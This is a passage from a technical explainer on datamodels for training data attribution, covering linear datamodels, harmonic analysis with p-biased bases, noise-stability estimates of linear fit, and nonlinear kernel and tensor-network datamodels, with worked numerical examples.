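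2. Record its margin on every test image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Repeat this for 300,000 random halves.
4. For each test image, fit the weights θ_i with LASSO.

Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, or about 59 days for all of them. Without LASSO's penalty on large weights, datamodels fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted new outputs worse than datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks with the best penalty.

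On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with actual margins averaged over 100 networks. But this correlation was computed over all the test images together, and some images are much easier than others. If the variance in average margin between images were ten times the variance caused by the choice of training half, even predicting a constant for each image would give a correlation of 0.95. Plots for three individual images also show a strong linear relationship, but an R² for each image would measure additivity more directly.

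Ilyas and colleagues also removed selected groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. The predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. For about half of 300 test images, the datamodels predicted that removing 250 or fewer training images would cause a misclassification. Retraining confirmed such predictions for more than 90 percent of the 300 images. Datamodels are therefore useful for finding influential groups, even if the effects are not exactly additive.

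### A basis for unequal probabilities

Parity functions are not orthogonal when masks keep each example with a probability p other than 1/2. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, use a basis that works for any p between 0 and 1. For a single example, the basis function is

φ_i(m) = (m_i − p)/√(p(1 − p))

The function φ_i has mean 0 and variance 1. With p = 0.9, for instance, it is 1/3 if the mask keeps example i and −3 if it does not. For a set T, φ_T is the product of φ_i over the examples i in T. These functions are orthonormal because the mask entries are independent. At p = 1/2, φ_T equals the parity function χ_T if T has an even number of examples and −χ_T if it has an odd number.

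Let F_p(T) be the coefficients of f in this basis. Parseval's identity still holds, so the best linear datamodel consists of the constant and the single-example terms of f. Its weights are

θ_i = F_p({i})/√(p(1 − p))

and its mean squared error is the sum of F_p(T)² over all T with two or more examples. Each θ_i is the average gain from adding example i to a random set of the others, which at p = 1/2 is the Banzhaf value. LASSO shrinks every F_p({i}) by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero.

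The share of variance that a linear datamodel can explain depends on p, as AND and OR on two examples show:

| p | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 18% |

Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that a function could behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, but they doubt that a trained network changes much when its training set grows by 20 percent.

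The weights depend on p too. Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly if its training set includes at least one of five near-duplicates. Each duplicate matters only if the other four are missing, so its weight is (1 − p)⁴, which is 0.66 at p = 0.1 but only 0.06 at p = 0.5. This may explain why Ilyas and colleagues found near-duplicates of one test image when they fitted datamodels to random tenths of the training set, but not when they used random halves.

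### Estimating the error without a datamodel

Fitting a weight for each of N examples can take a number of training runs proportional to N. Saunshi and colleagues show that estimating only the error of the best linear datamodel takes far fewer. They train networks on pairs of overlapping sets, where the second is a noisy copy of the first with a share 1 − ρ of its mask entries redrawn. Grouped by degree, the noise stability (the average product of the two outputs) is

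h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + ⋯

where B_k is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms with k examples. When ρ is small, the terms beyond ρ² are tiny, so a few measurements are enough to estimate B₀ and B₁. Subtracting both from h(1), the mean squared output, gives the error of the best linear datamodel.

For example, suppose that the output is 1 if the training set includes at least two of three similar images and 0 otherwise, with p = 1/2. Then B₀ = 1/4, B₁ = 3/16, B₂ = 0 and B₃ = 1/16, so perfect measurements would give:

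| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(ρ) | 0.25 | 0.26881 | 0.288 | 0.5 |

The parabola through the first three points has a slope at zero of

(4h(0.1) − 3h(0) − h(0.2))/0.2 ≈ 0.186

which is the estimate of B₁. The estimated error is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.186 = 0.064, close to the true value of 1/16 = 0.0625. Since the variance is 1/4, the best linear datamodel has an R² of 0.75.

Saunshi and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε³ runs are enough to estimate the error to within ε, regardless of the number of training examples. But the method relies on small differences, so it can need many runs in practice. With 600 pairs, each average in the example would have a standard error of about 0.018, almost as large as the difference between h(0) and h(0.1).

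### Noise from random initialisation

Two networks trained on the same examples usually differ, because training starts from random weights and often presents the data in random order. Both papers therefore try to explain the average output over many runs. If researchers train only one network per mask, each value of f includes independent random noise. Almost all of this noise falls in high-degree terms, so it can be mistaken for interaction.

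If f is exactly additive with a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1, even a perfect datamodel would predict the outputs of single networks with an R² of only 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues therefore compare their datamodels' error with the error of predicting the true average output for each training set, which is the lowest error that any function of the mask can achieve.

In the noise-stability method, independent noise cancels when the product of two networks' outputs is averaged. But squaring one network's output to compute h(1) adds the noise variance to h(1), and therefore to the estimated error. Multiplying the outputs of two networks trained on the same set from different random seeds avoids this. Saunshi and colleagues trained ten networks per set, and averaging the ten outputs reduces the noise variance to a tenth.

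### How linear are the margins?

Saunshi and colleagues applied their method to 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, with p = 1/2. For each of three values of ρ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), they drew 600 pairs of training sets and trained 12,000 networks. At ρ = 0.1, the two sets in a pair share about 2,750 images on average, compared with 2,500 for independent sets.

For almost half of 1,000 test images, the estimated error was less than 10 percent of h(1). The fit was worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin was close to zero. The estimates were somewhat noisy, since repeating the calculation with smaller values of ρ gave estimates whose rank correlation with the originals was about 0.8.

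Both findings depend on dividing by h(1), which includes the squared average margin B₀. A linear datamodel reproduces this average even if its weights explain none of the variation. In the three-image example, the error is 12.5 percent of h(1) but 25 percent of the variance. Suppose a margin has a variance of 1, half of it from interactions. The error is then 5 percent of h(1) (0.5/10) if the average margin is 3, but 50 percent if the average is 0. The fit could therefore look worse near the decision boundary even if interactions were no stronger there.

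The noise stabilities suggest that this matters in practice. For about 44 percent of the test images, h(ρ)/h(1) was above 0.9. With ρ no greater than 0.2, a ratio that high requires B₀ to be at least 87 percent of h(1). The margin of each of these images therefore varies little compared with its average, but the high ratio does not show how much of that variation is additive.

### When the influences of a group add up

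Saunshi and colleagues also derive the effect of removing a group I of examples, averaged over random training sets:

p Σ θ_i − Σ (−1)^|T| (p/(1 − p))^(|T|/2) F_p(T)

The first sum is over the examples in I, and the second is over all subsets T of I with at least two examples. The factor p appears because a random training set includes each example with probability p. At p = 1/2, the additive prediction is that removing both examples lowers the average output by 0.5 under either AND or OR. The actual drop is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 under AND and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 under OR.

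A linear datamodel with a small error can still be wrong about large groups of examples. The upper bound on the second sum is the square root of the datamodel's error multiplied by (1 − p)^(−|I|/2). For a group of ten examples at p = 1/2, this multiplier is 32.

The effects of training examples can be far from additive when the output has a threshold. Suppose that a network classifies a test image correctly if its training set includes at least six of eleven similar images, and that p = 0.9. Each of these images has a weight of only 0.0015, because it matters only when exactly five of the other ten are present. If the effects were additive, removing five of the images would lower the probability of a correct answer by 0.0067. The actual drop is 0.47, about 70 times as large. Saunshi and colleagues give a lower bound for this ratio that grows exponentially with the size of the group. The proof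 uses approximations for large groups, so the bound is not exact for small ones, and the formula would give 125 in this example.

They suggest that datamodels avoid this problem partly because they predict margins instead of probabilities. A probability can stay close to 1 while the evidence for the correct class weakens, and then fall suddenly. If the probability is a sigmoid of an additive function, its log-odds are exactly additive, so the influence of any group of training examples on the log-odds is the sum of their individual influences. The margin that Ilyas and colleagues use is similar to the log-odds. Additivity could arise this way, but the argument assumes that the log-odds are additive and does not prove it for trained networks.

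### Interactions in CIFAR-10

Butler and colleagues looked for interactions among training images with ProxySPEX, which extracts Fourier terms from decision trees fitted to the outputs. They used the masks and margins that Ilyas and colleagues had published for 300,000 networks, so they did not need to train new image networks. With n = 50,000 training images, 300,000 masks is about 0.4 times n log₂ n, whereas the experiments on prompts used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n. They analysed 60 test images, six from each class.

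The Fourier terms were converted into AND terms, which were then sorted by the classes of their training images. Training images of the same class as the test image tend to raise its margin, while images of other classes tend to lower it. A positive AND term therefore counts as synergistic if all its training images share the test image's class. If at least one belongs to another class, a negative term counts as synergistic. Terms with the opposite sign count as redundant in each case.

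The redundant pairs were typically training images that closely resembled the test image and each other. Some synergistic sets contained images from different classes, and Butler and colleagues suggest that these images together shape a decision boundary that none could shape alone.

They describe their definitions as a heuristic. For one frog image, the strongest "synergistic" pair was two redundant bird images, and they attribute this to larger interactions involving the same images. The pair's Fourier coefficient would be a more reliable guide than its AND term, because the AND term describes training sets with none of the other 49,998 images, while every network in the data was trained on 25,000 images.

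The study illustrates what a nonlinear datamodel can find, but it does not measure the gain over a linear one, because Butler and colleagues do not report an R² or a comparison with LASSO for these images. Choosing the strongest pair for each test image will also usually produce an example, even if the apparent interaction is noise. Among about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, the largest coefficient arising by chance would be about six standard errors from zero. Retraining without one image, without the other, and without both would directly test a proposed pair.

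### Nonlinear datamodels

Interactions may be easier to see when each part is a large group of examples. Suppose that the output is the square root of the share of 1,000 similar images that are in the training set. Random masks that keep or drop each image separately nearly always keep between 450 and 550 of them. The square root is almost a straight line over this range, so an additive approximation has an R² of about 0.9999. If the parts are two blocks of 500 images, the output is 0 with neither block, 0.71 with one and 1 with both, and the R² falls to 0.92. An output can therefore be nearly linear in single examples and still have substantial interactions among groups.

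A formula that predicts outputs from training data can be nonlinear. *MAGIC* (2025), for example, defines predictive data attribution as approximating the output by any explicit function of the training data. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) compares linear datamodels with a kernel method that gives similar predictions for similar masks. The kernel depends only on the number of entries in which two masks differ. As with the kernels of wide networks, its eigenfunctions are parity functions and its eigenvalues shrink as degree increases. It can therefore represent interactions, but it favours those among few entries.

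In one classification task, the weights of a linear datamodel had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects of removing single examples and retraining. This does not test whether the effect of removing several examples equals the sum of their individual effects. For a small network trained on different subsets of points near its decision boundary, the linear datamodel failed to capture the points' joint effects, while the kernel method succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the kernel method reduced the residual error from 4.4 to 1.0. The method's efficient version estimates most outcomes from gradients instead of retraining, with an average relative error of about 1 percent on CIFAR-10. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) extends the kernel approach to data with several modalities, such as images and text, and treats each modality of an example as a separate part.

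*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of simplicity. The simpler of its two models is a sum of a few products, each with one factor a_i + b_i m_i for every group of training data. An AND or a parity function of any number of groups is a single product, and an OR is 1 minus a product. All three therefore have short descriptions, although each needs many terms in the Fourier expansion, the AND expansion or both. The second model, a tensor train, arranges the groups in a chain and multiplies small matrices instead of single numbers.

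Heidari and colleagues tested these models on a task with 24 groups of training data. Each question required applying three relations in turn, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups that taught the same relation were redundant, while groups that taught different relations were complementary. They trained a new transformer on each of 1,024 subsets and measured the normalised prediction error on other subsets.

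| Datamodel | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 |
| With pairs | 0.348 |
| With pairs and triples | 0.342 |
| Kernel | 0.257 |
| Sum of products | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 |

This task was designed to contain strong interactions, so the table shows that linear datamodels can fail badly, not that they usually do. In a more ordinary test, Qwen2-7B, a language model, was fine-tuned on different combinations of facts about sport and music. The average R² on new subsets was 0.579 for the linear datamodel, 0.565 with pair terms added and 0.668 for a sum of products. Averaging several such sums raised the average R² to 0.734. These results suggest interactions among more than two groups, although the pair model may also have had too many weights for the data.

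On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the differences were much smaller. With 128 observed subsets, the median error in estimated Shapley values was 0.356 for the linear datamodel and 0.329 for the tensor train. Across all the numbers of subsets tested, the results favoured low-degree and kernel models over tensor networks.
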